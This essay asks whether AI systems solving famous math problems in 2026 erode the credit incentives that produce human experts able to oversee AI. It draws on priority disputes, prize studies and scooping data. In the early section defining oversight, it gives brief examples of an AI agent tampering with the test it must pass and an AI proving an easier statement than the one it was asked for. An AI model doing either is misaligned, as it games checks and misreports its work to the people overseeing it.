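# Will AI erode the credit incentives that produce human experts capable of overseeing it?

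## The question and the argument behind it

Scientists spend a decade or more learning to do independent research. They persist partly for credit, which means recognition from other researchers for their contributions and the jobs, grants and students it brings. An established way to earn credit in mathematics is to solve a problem that others have attempted without success. In 2026, AI systems began solving many such problems. If this leaves less credit for people to win, in mathematics or any other field where the same may happen, will enough of them still go through the long training needed to check and direct AI?

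A doctoral student in her second year might find a promising approach to a known conjecture and expect the work to take two years. A few years ago, she would have had to fear only that the approach would fail or that a rival would finish first. Now someone might also give the conjecture to an AI system next month and get back a proof. Her own proof might then do little for her career, because under the priority rule, credit for a result goes to whoever establishes it first. If the chance of this happening is 1% in any given month, the conjecture has a 79% chance of still being open after 24 months. At 3% a month, the chance is 48%.

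She cannot look up the true rate, and good mathematicians have guessed badly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Terence Tao of UCLA had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. It came in November 2026. Some students are already acting on the risk. One respondent to the survey in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) feared to "sink two months into a problem" that an AI would then solve in one go, and had lost the will to start at least two projects.

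Her conjecture may or may not be a prestige problem, an open problem so well known that solving it makes a mathematician's reputation. The unit distance problem in geometry was certainly one. Noga Alon of Princeton called it "arguably the best known problem" in its subfield, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Solving such a problem brings concrete rewards. Howlett (2026) wrote in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that any one of three AI results from the summer would, a few months earlier, have been enough to get a young mathematician a high-profile publication and a tenure-track job.

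That job is a late stage of the expert pipeline, the path from student through doctorate and junior posts to independent expert. A number theorist's path might include an undergraduate degree, a doctorate of about five years and one or two postdoctoral posts (short research jobs) before a permanent position, where she picks her own problems and trains her own students. People can leave at any point, and most of the sacrifice comes before most of the reward.

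Overseeing an AI system means setting its task, judging its output and conduct, and correcting or stopping it. A mathematician does this when she asks an AI for a proof, notices that it has proved an easier statement than the one she posed, and tells it to try again. An engineer does this when he reads an AI agent's log, sees that the agent is tampering with the test it has to pass, and shuts it down.

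### What AI solved in 2026

In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level math questions. Nobody's reputation depended on the questions. The models solved more than half, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* compared to finishing graduate school.

On 20 May an internal OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit, with n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0 (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which states that a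 polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if it is reversible near every point. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. OpenAI announced ten further results in August.

In September, the Navier–Stokes problem became the first Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in 20 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. It was unclear from the start who deserved the credit. Howlett described an "opaque combination" of Anthropic and OpenAI models, while Williams attributes the solution to OpenAI and mentions accusations that the company had bullied two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof.

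Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had put to its model. The figure of "over 700 solutions" that circulated afterwards is a count of papers. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 235, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The time and money each result took may matter more to the student than the number of results. She was planning to spend two years, while the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that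 very roughly at between $100 and $1,000.

One paper in the release was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all of those zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, a partial answer that went far beyond any earlier result. The full answer came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

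Alpöge did not publish a paper in the usual sense. He published a formal proof: a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. It ran to 17 million lines. Written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By the next day volunteers had verified it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), set out how. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics in Lean.) They checked four things:

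1. The hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, is the one mathematicians mean. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same output file.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is that same statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

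Torres points out that none of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Formal proofs are now also used to establish priority. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes papers served as a time-stamp for a theorem whose readable version was still to come.

### The argument from credit

Four premises lead from results like these to a worry about oversight.

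1. Credit for solving problems helps draw people into expert training and keep them there.
2. AI reduces the credit people can win this way, and no other recognition fills the gap.
3. So fewer capable people complete the training.
4. Overseeing AI needs experts of this kind.

Conclusion: AI erodes the capacity to oversee it.

Premise 1 requires only that some people who would have entered or stayed in mathematics will not do so once the credit shrinks. It is compatible with most mathematicians doing mathematics because they love it, and even those who leave or never enter need not care about fame. A student who only wants to understand prime numbers still needs a salary, and credit is a large part of the evidence hiring committees have.

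Premise 2 contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. AI might leave plenty of credit to win, for instance if mathematicians give full honours to a person who steers an AI to a proof. Or AI might take away nearly all the credit for solving problems, while universities and prize committees come to honour other work just as much, such as posing good questions or explaining a machine's proof so that others can use it. The October release gives an example of the credit that could be lost. *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (The Straits Times, 2026) opens with one mathematician's reaction that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the prize that many regard as the highest in the field.

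Whether the "so" in premise 3 holds depends on how many strong applicants are lost and how many remain. A doctoral programme with five strong applicants for every place can lose two of them and still fill the place with someone as good, but a programme with only one has no equally good replacement. Headcounts may also understate the loss, since a programme could stay full while its most able applicants go elsewhere. The premise is therefore about capable people completing the training, rather than about enrolment.

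Premise 4 links people who can prove hard theorems with people who can tell whether an AI system is doing what it should, but these groups need not overlap. They sometimes do. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July, announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. His example doesn't show that oversight in general depends on people with his sort of training, and the answer may vary with the field and with what the AI is doing. Most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics because AI has advanced fastest on prestige problems there, but the argument has the same form for any discipline that rewards discovery. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions.

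The conclusion is about oversight capacity, which is how much oversight of a given quality the available people and tools can deliver. The number of experts could fall while capacity held steady or rose, if better software let each expert do more. The conclusion therefore has to mean that capacity ends up lower than it would have been with the lost experts. That could still be serious if the amount of AI work that needs checking grows in the meantime.

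The argument also depends on all four premises being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. And because each premise is a matter of degree, the effect could be small even if all four are true.

### The argument from skill

A second argument for the same conclusion does not depend on credit. People who work with AI may lose skills because AI now does the work that used them, which is usually called deskilling. Trainees may never gain those skills because AI does the work that would have taught them, which can be called missed skill formation. If overseeing AI requires those skills, then AI erodes the capacity to oversee it, even if every student stays in the field and the rewards remain as generous.

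Mathematicians have voiced this worry. Understanding AI reports that AI can now solve the tractable problems on which graduate students traditionally learn to do research. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, another Fields medallist, told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. One of the students who answered Brandenberger and colleagues had started asking AI to digest difficult arguments, and found that each struggle skipped made the next one harder.

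Discussions of the question often merge the two arguments. Understanding AI retells a story about the mathematician William Thurston, who early in his career proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations (a way of slicing up geometric spaces into layers). He was better at proving theorems than at explaining his ideas, and other mathematicians left the area until it died. The article suggests that AI could have the same effect: impenetrable proofs would remove people's motivation to think deeply, younger mathematicians would have less to do, and the profession would struggle to train its next generation. The loss of motivation is part of the argument from credit, at least where the motive is recognition, while having less to practise on is part of the argument from skill. Thurston himself drew a different lesson, that people want personal understanding more than they want answers.

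Lost credit and deskilling are easy to confuse because a single event can cause both. When an AI solves a small problem that an adviser had been saving for a first-year student, the student loses a first publication and months of practice. But either can happen without the other. A field with good jobs might keep all its students yet produce graduates who have never worked through a hard proof on their own, or it might lose half its students and train the rest as thoroughly as before. Lost credit mainly affects people still deciding whether to enter or stay in a field, so its full effect on the supply of senior experts could take a decade or more to appear, whereas deskilling could affect people who already oversee AI.

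The two arguments also need different evidence. Testing the argument from credit requires knowing why people choose research careers and what they do when the rewards change. Testing the argument from skill requires comparing what people can do unaided before and after they start relying on a machine, or after learning with and without one. Professions that automated earlier than mathematics can supply such comparisons. The arguments share only premise 4, that oversight needs this kind of expertise. Both would fail if that premise were false, but the argument from skill would be unaffected if credit turned out not to matter to anyone's career choice.

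The two accounts also call for different remedies, which is the practical reason to keep them separate. Suppose lost credit cuts the number of people who finish their training by a fifth, and lack of practice makes those who do finish a fifth less effective as overseers. What people contribute to oversight then falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of its former level. A reformer who blamed the whole fall on credit and fully repaired the prizes and hiring rules would restore it only to 80%.

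## What scientific credit is and what it does

Repairing the prizes and hiring rules of mathematics would help only if credit draws people into training and keeps them there, which is premise 1. Testing that premise requires separating the effect of credit from the effects of money, authorship and the pleasure of solving a problem, which tend to come with it.

A more prestigious prize can carry far less money. When Borjas and Doran studied the Fields Medal in *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), it came with $15,000, while the less prestigious Abel Prize came with nearly $1 million. Authorship is a claim to credit, but readers may credit someone else. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, one of whom liked to put his name last on joint papers so that his younger colleagues would get more of the glory. He expected it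 to make little difference, since "people will credit me anyway for the whole thing". The pleasure of solving a problem doesn't depend on getting credit. A mathematician can enjoy a week of work on a problem even if she then gets no credit because someone had already solved it.

*What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (Lam, 2010) uses names for these rewards from a 1992 book by the economists Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin. The "puzzle" is the satisfaction of solving something, the "ribbon" is recognition, and the "gold" is money. Recognition often leads to money, because a professor's salary depends on the recognition she has already earned.

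Hardly anyone outside research cares who gets credit for a discovery. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) imagine someone curing cancer by typing a one-line prompt and letting AI agents run for three years. The world would clearly be better off, even if other researchers had hoped to make the discovery themselves. Within research, they argue, credit works as a currency, and something else would have to replace it if it lost its value.

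### Why scientists fight over who was first

Bitter disputes over priority, such as Newton and Leibniz's over the calculus, recur throughout the history of science. Merton's earlier paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), argues that the scientists in these disputes were defending a rule that credit belongs to the discoverer. Scientists are expected to make original contributions, and once they publish a result anyone may use it, so recognition is nearly all they can keep. Merton thought vanity was an inadequate explanation because some of the combatants were otherwise modest, and because friends and compatriots with nothing to gain often joined in.

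Scientists were trying to beat one another to discoveries long before research became a mass occupation. Many readers of James Watson's 1968 memoir about the discovery of the structure of DNA thought the race it described was a product of modern, crowded science, a belief that Merton (1968) called a new piece of mythology in *Behavior patterns of scientists*.

Walter Hagstrom, another sociologist, described the arrangement in *The Scientific Community* (1965) as something like an exchange of gifts. A scientist gives her colleagues a result, and those who accept it owe her recognition. Salaries and other material rewards mainly reinforce this exchange.

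Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described scientific credit in more commercial terms in *Laboratory Life* (1979), after Latour had spent nearly two years observing a biology laboratory in California. A grant pays for equipment, the equipment produces data, the data support a paper, the paper earns credit, and the credit helps to win the next grant. On this view scientists are like investors, because they want credit largely for what they can do with it. The doctoral student with the conjecture would go through a similar cycle without the equipment. Her proof becomes a paper, the paper gets her a postdoctoral post, and the post gives her three years to prove something else.

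The difference between these accounts matters for premise 1. If Hagstrom is right, a student who loses credit loses her colleagues' thanks, which she might be able to do without, whereas on Latour and Woolgar's account she loses the means to continue her work, even if she cares little for praise. The two accounts are compatible, and Merton held both that peer recognition is a reward in itself and that scientists can convert it into better facilities for further work.

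Merton cites studies by Harriet Zuckerman and by Stephen and Jonathan Cole, who found that scientists whose early work won recognition were more productive later than those whose early work did not. Recognition may have given them time, money and encouragement. It is equally possible that better scientists get noticed sooner and would have produced more anyway. We can't tell which explanation is right simply by comparing the two groups.

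Scientists also give credit unevenly. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the recognition. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who have receive more. A laureate in physics told Zuckerman that early in his career it had irritated him to see a famous physicist get the credit for something he had also worked out, and that now he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Such injustices may even out over a long career, but a student who leaves after four years has only been through the stage when more famous scientists get most of the credit. Premise 1 is therefore about the decisions of people for whom credit is already scarcest.

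### How credit divides the work

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), explained why it might make sense to reward whoever makes a discovery first. A university cannot tell how hard a mathematician is working, so it can hardly pay her for effort. It can reward results, and if only the first result counts, she has reason to work quickly and publish promptly. This is risky for researchers, because someone who comes second may have worked just as hard for no reward. That is one reason universities also pay a steady salary for teaching.

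Researchers in the system that Dasgupta and David described also have a great deal of freedom to choose their own projects, as the economist Williams notes in *Scientific workforce* (2015), a lecture at MIT. With nobody directing them, they might all choose the same project. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the desire for credit can help to solve this problem.

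Suppose four researchers want to solve a problem. Method A has a 0.5 chance of success with one person working on it, 0.7 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.85 with four. Method B has a 0.3 chance with one person and 0.45 with two. The two methods succeed or fail independently. If all four researchers choose A, the method that looks better, the chance of a solution is 0.85. The best split is three on A and one on B, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, because the problem stays unsolved only if both methods fail. Moving a second person to B lowers the chance to 1 − 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.835.

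Now let the people on each method share its expected credit equally, counting a success as 1.

| Split | Chance of a solution | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on A | 0.85 | 0.213 | – |
| 3 on A, 1 on B | 0.86 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| 2 on A, 2 on B | 0.835 | 0.350 | 0.225 |

When all four are on A, any of them can do better by switching to B. When two are on each, either person on B can do better by switching to A. With three on A and one on B, nobody gains by moving. A person who left A would go from 0.267 to 0.225, and the person on B would go from 0.3 to 0.213 by joining the others. Four people who care only about their own credit thus end up in the arrangement that is best for everyone else, although in this case it is only one percentage point better than having all four on A.

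Credit is not the only motive that could produce this split. Four people who cared only that somebody solved the problem would choose the same split, provided each knew what the others were doing. But if each conscientiously backed the method that the evidence favours, they would make the mistake of all choosing the same method, because they all have the same evidence.

The calculation also leaves out which method finishes first when both succeed, which happens 24% of the time under the best split. Under the priority rule, if each method is equally likely to finish first, the person on B can expect only 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18. She would do better on A, so all four people choose A. She would need to win about 64% of those races for B to be worth choosing. A fast rival method can therefore drive people away from a useful one that is as likely to work as before.

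*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) gives the rule a more general defence. Strevens treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to divide resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule divides them especially well when a second discovery of the same thing would benefit society little. That condition seems to hold for a physical constant or the structure of a molecule. It fits mathematics less well, because a second proof of a theorem may explain what the first left obscure.

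Critics of the rule think the race for priority already distorts research. In a 2017 talk, *Perverse incentives*, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, listed the reward for being first among the perverse incentives in mathematics. He also listed the lack of recognition for incomplete ideas and the low value the profession places on expository work. When incomplete ideas earn little recognition, someone with half a proof has a reason to keep it to herself, even if a colleague could supply the other half in a week. The low value placed on exposition helps to explain how mathematicians could abandon a field like foliations after Thurston's theorems. According to the blog post *Merton’s sociology of science* (2009), Merton himself connected the emphasis on originality and priority with fraud and plagiarism.

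These are good reasons to want a better system, but they hardly count against premise 1. Nobody would hide half a proof, let alone fake a result, for a reward they didn't care about. The criticism does suggest that credit has attracted and kept people who are good at finding results first, and they may not be the same people who are good at checking or explaining other people's work.

### What a prestige problem does besides giving credit

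A prestige problem rewards the person who solves it, gives hiring committees a test of her ability, and builds her skill while she works on it.

The test works because committee members know that capable people tried to solve the open problem and failed, and that the candidate could not have looked up the answer. They can know this without following the proof or even knowing the subfield. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, point out that committees deciding on hiring, tenure and grants both judge past work and predict future ability. To predict well, a committee has to know what the candidate contributed, which was difficult long before AI. Merton quotes a laureate as saying that when a young scientist has published only with a well-known colleague, people ask "How much is really his own contribution?"

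The test may be a weaker predictor of performance outside universities, which matters if the overseers of AI will mostly work in companies and government agencies. In a job-market paper on scientists who move into industry, Boudou found a correlation of only 0.28 between productivity in academia and productivity in industry, and it had been falling. Differences in academic output therefore account for about 8% of the variation in industrial output. In fields where the two were less closely aligned, firms were more likely to hire people whom they later laid off. These findings don't directly measure skill at overseeing AI, but they are a reason not to assume that whoever does best at research will do best at a related job.

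Doing research exercises a person's skills whether or not anyone is watching. Castellacci and colleagues describe doctoral training as an apprenticeship in which students learn to write by writing and to code by debugging, and struggle with statistical output until they can see the patterns in it. Someone working on a hard conjecture similarly learns which techniques fail and why, though most students get this practice from less ambitious problems.

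A problem can exercise a person's skills, test them and earn the person a reward, but it doesn't always do all three. Someone who works on a conjecture for two years without success gets plenty of exercise but has little to show a committee. Someone who stumbles on a short counterexample in an afternoon gets the reward with hardly any exercise. Someone who completes an independent proof a month after a rival has had all the exercise and has arguably passed the same test, but under the priority rule the rival gets the reward.

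Some prestige problems also draw attention to a field and its open questions. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems partly to show that the frontier of mathematics was still open and to stress the value of working on its deepest questions. A million-dollar prize makes a teenager more likely to hear about the Riemann hypothesis, and it might draw people into mathematics who have no real hope of winning.

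### How strongly credit motivates people

The economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) examined whether scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to do open science. The ablest scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, so comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading. Stern instead compared the job offers that each young biologist had received from different employers. The offers that allowed more open science tended to pay less. Sauermann and Roach, who later studied the same question, summarise his finding as higher wage offers from firms that restrict publishing.

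It is less clear why the biologists accepted lower pay. Williams's lecture describes Stern's "preference effect" as a taste for both recognition and dealing with other people in one's discipline. Publishing also preserves the option of returning to a university job. The lower pay is therefore good evidence that scientists value taking part in open science, but it doesn't show how much they value recognition alone. The evidence also comes from people who had already finished their training, whereas premise 1 is largely about people who have not yet finished theirs.

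Asking scientists about their motives has its own problems. Lam interviewed 36 academics at five British research universities and surveyed 735. The question about motives went to those with links to industry, about 500 of whom answered, and it asked why they had those links rather than why they did science at all. The shares who called each motive important or very important were:

| Motive for working with industry | Share |
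|---|---|
| Funding and other research resources | 83% |
| Applying research results | 70% |
| Exchanging knowledge | 66% |
| Satisfying intellectual curiosity | 59% |
| Building networks | 59% |
| Making their research more visible | 48% |
| Jobs or placements for students | 41% |
| Personal income | 27% |

Lam concludes that most of these academics sought recognition and that money mattered to far fewer. The conclusion about money looks fairly safe, although people may understate their interest in it, as Lam acknowledges. The conclusion about recognition depends on counting research funding as a form of recognition, on the grounds that scientists want funding to do work that will win them recognition. They might also want it to satisfy their curiosity. Between the two items closest to pure recognition and pure curiosity, curiosity leads by 59% to 48% overall, and it also leads in every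 group for which Lam gives figures.

A third approach is to see what happens to people after they win a major prize. Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with mathematicians of similar standing who never received the medal. They drew the second group from the winners of six other prizes, and for the main comparison kept the 43 whose early work other mathematicians had cited most. The comparison is unusually fair because chance has played a large part in who wins. The medal is awarded only once every four years, to people no older than 40. According to an obituary they quote, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won had he been born three weeks and a day later.

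The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the medal. After that the medallists produced between 0.9 and 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from their own record and the contenders' output, a fall of roughly 20%. They also took on slightly fewer students. About half of the fall in papers came from medallists moving into unfamiliar fields, where each paper takes longer. They seem to have been following their curiosity once they no longer had to worry about what would impress a committee. The rest of the fall may mean that the hope of a medal had been driving them and that they eased off once they had it. The pattern doesn't hold for every prize. Borjas and Doran cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for economists under 40, whose winners became more productive afterwards. They suspect that the committee for that medal can foresee who is about to do well.

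The contenders who missed out on a Fields Medal may be more informative about premise 1. They went on publishing at about the same rate after their last chance had gone. If the medal had been their main reason for working, they should have slowed down. But they could still win other honours, which weakens the inference. The sample also includes them only because they did win such honours, some of them late in life, so it would probably miss anyone who gave up in disappointment at 40. And all of them already had secure careers, unlike a 26-year-old deciding whether to apply for a second postdoctoral post.

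There is a case, then, for the rival view that curiosity is researchers' main motive. Researchers also do a lot of work that earns them almost no credit. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that researchers spent more than 100 million hours in 2020 on peer review for journals, most of which is anonymous. This is encouraging for oversight, since reviewing is a form of checking. Some of the scientists Lam interviewed wanted their work to be useful to society, a motive that doesn't fit neatly into Lam's categories of puzzle, ribbon and gold, although Lam counts it as part of the puzzle. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, turned down both a Fields Medal and the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize.

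Perelman did that work, however, on a salary from a research institute in St Petersburg, and premise 1 seems strongest where credit decides who gets such a salary. Credit is one of several motives, and judging by the evidence from Stern, Lam, and Borjas and Doran, it could well be weaker than curiosity for many people. But curiosity can itself depend on the race to be first. Gusev and Bernal Neira suspect that a puzzle may be less satisfying when a machine has already solved it.

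Premise 1 is probably true, but it is unclear how many people would leave if credit shrank, because the medallists, contenders and employed biologists had all come through the years in which most people drop out. A better test would be an event that suddenly made jobs and recognition scarcer for everyone in a field, such as the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1991.

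## What AI solutions do to the credit for solving problems

The argument from credit fails if researchers can still earn as much credit as they could before AI, however much they care about it. Premise 2 starts with the claim that AI leaves them less to earn. The most obvious way this could happen is pre-emption, where an AI system solves a problem that a person is still working on.

### Coming second to a machine

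Suppose AI solves a given problem at a constant rate of λ a year, and a person with no human rivals needs T years to solve it. The person will be first only if the problem stays open for all T years. If we divide those years into n short periods, the chance that the problem stays open through a given period is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance that it stays open through all n is about (1 − λT/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), which is the person's chance of being first.

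| Years needed (T) | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.12 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The middle column is close to the 1% a month in the doctoral student's milder case. Long projects suffer most. Without AI, a four-year problem is as good a use of time as a one-year problem if it brings four times the credit. At λ = 0.5 it has to bring about ten times the credit, even for someone who drops a problem the moment an AI solves it and starts another. (Her credit per year of work is Vλ/(e^(λT) − 1), where V is the credit for a solution.)

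Nobody knows the true rate, and it isn't constant. OpenAI's October attempt fully solved about 6% of the problems the company gave its model. If someone made one such attempt a year with the same success, the problem in a four-year project would have a 78% chance of staying open until the project ended. With one attempt a month, the chance would be about 5%. Later attempts will be on the harder problems that remain, but they will also use better models. People can also use AI to work faster. At λ = 0.5, cutting a project from four years to one raises the chance of finishing first from 14% to 61%.

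The rate may also depend on how close people are to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on the equations of fluid flow, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which about 10,000 agents had produced in 88 hours. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of the pair's progress, while OpenAI says that his Codex prompts had no influence on it. Both could be true. If Buckmaster is right, getting close to a solution can lead an AI company to step in and solve the problem first, which gives people a reason to keep quiet about promising ideas.

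A team that comes second can still get some credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much second-place teams lose in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, a team must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it secret for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them had made it public. The winner was hard to predict from the teams' records, so most of the later difference between winners and losers probably comes from winning or losing the race.

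Losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so credit was far from winner-takes-all. Five years later, scientists from the losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, and novices' later work received 34% fewer.

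Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen. The biologists were far too gloomy.

| | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a losing paper still gets published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Young mathematicians may exaggerate the threat from AI in the same way, and so avoid long problems more than the real risk warrants. But mathematicians have also erred in the other direction, as Tao did over the Riemann hypothesis.

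The loss from coming second is probably larger in mathematics, because a second proof adds no certainty to a theorem that Lean has already checked, although it may explain more, while a second protein structure helps to confirm the first. The biologists who came second had also finished their work, whereas a student who is halfway through a proof when the AI's version appears may have nothing to publish. Biologists whom a rival overtook at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures and added more analysis of what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost attention. A mathematician could similarly turn half a proof into a paper on the method, if the method is new.

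Fear of coming second also affects the quality of the work. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that more promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams completed them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. In mathematics, Lean can catch errors in a rushed proof, but it can't ensure that the proof is well explained.

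### A weaker test of ability

A mathematician who solves a problem first may still get less credit than she once would have, because a committee can infer less from the result. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, makes this argument most fully in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He thinks the lasting value of mathematics lies in concepts, meaning the definitions and frameworks that make hard things easy to see. Nobody can measure their value objectively, but people could rarely solve a famous conjecture without inventing a new concept, so the profession rewarded theorems and got concepts as well. A solved conjecture was, in his words, "a cryptographic proof that you had come up with a genuine conceptual innovation".

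He uses his own career as an example. He made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for a family of symmetry groups, but he considers this a lesser achievement than two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions was key to the proof. Committees didn't have to judge it themselves, because the theorem was evidence of its value. Once an AI system can prove such a theorem without producing a concept people can use, a theorem is no longer evidence that there is a useful concept behind it.

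The link was never perfect, since people have always solved some problems by luck or brute force, and AI proofs sometimes contain ideas that experts admire. But events since Bessis wrote in April have tended to support his view. He described a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company proves the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean.

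AI also weakens the credit for ordinary papers. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex, with no specialised system, on five problems about Banach spaces (infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length). The AI found essentially all of the proofs, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva judged that several of the results could have been papers on their own. They checked and edited everything, which took expertise, but if such a paper didn't disclose the AI's role, readers would assume that they had also found the arguments.

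An example with invented numbers shows how much a committee might lose. Suppose that one applicant in five is strong, and that 50% of strong applicants but only 5% of the others can produce a given kind of theorem. The probability that an applicant who has produced one is strong is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.04), or 71%. If AI raises the shares to 60% of strong applicants and 40% of the others, that probability falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%, which is little better than the 20% for an applicant chosen at random.

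Something like this is already happening to referees. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician and came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The submission disclosed some help from AI, but too vaguely for him to tell how much. He had no particular doubts about its correctness, but he could no longer presume that the author had engaged with the mathematics in the usual way.

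Journals may not try to restore that presumption. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports an emerging consensus on the editorial boards he belongs to that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI did. He agrees, but points out that hiring committees, which have long used journals as a proxy for ability, will now have to assess it themselves. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a strict rule for doing so, which subtracts from a person's contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if she did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. The rule subtracts more with every new model, so work that would count as a contribution when a student starts her thesis might no longer count when she finishes.

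### Who cleans up afterwards

An AI solution can also take away the reward for work that still needs doing. The clearest case is in sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal spheres together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work that included finding the densest packing in eight dimensions. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, started a project to translate her proof of that result into Lean. Others joined, and in 2025 they opened the project to volunteers. They welcomed AI companies and revised AI-written code until it met their standards.

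One of these companies, Math Inc, contributed in November 2025 and then went quiet. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, recalls Hariharan coming to his office a few months later, looking pale, after learning that the company had used its system Gauss to complete the whole formal proof. Gauss later formalised the 24-dimensional result too.

Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof by itself "close to worthless". The volunteers wanted a better understanding of the argument and library code that others could reuse. Gauss's code, which Bessis puts at 200,000 lines, provided neither. Someone would have to rework it, but the recognition comes from being first to formalise a theorem of that rank, and Math Inc had already done that. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal mathematics whom Bessis quotes, predicted that AI companies would turn the area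 into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

Even without AI, people can remove one another's incentive to write up a proof. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to do so.

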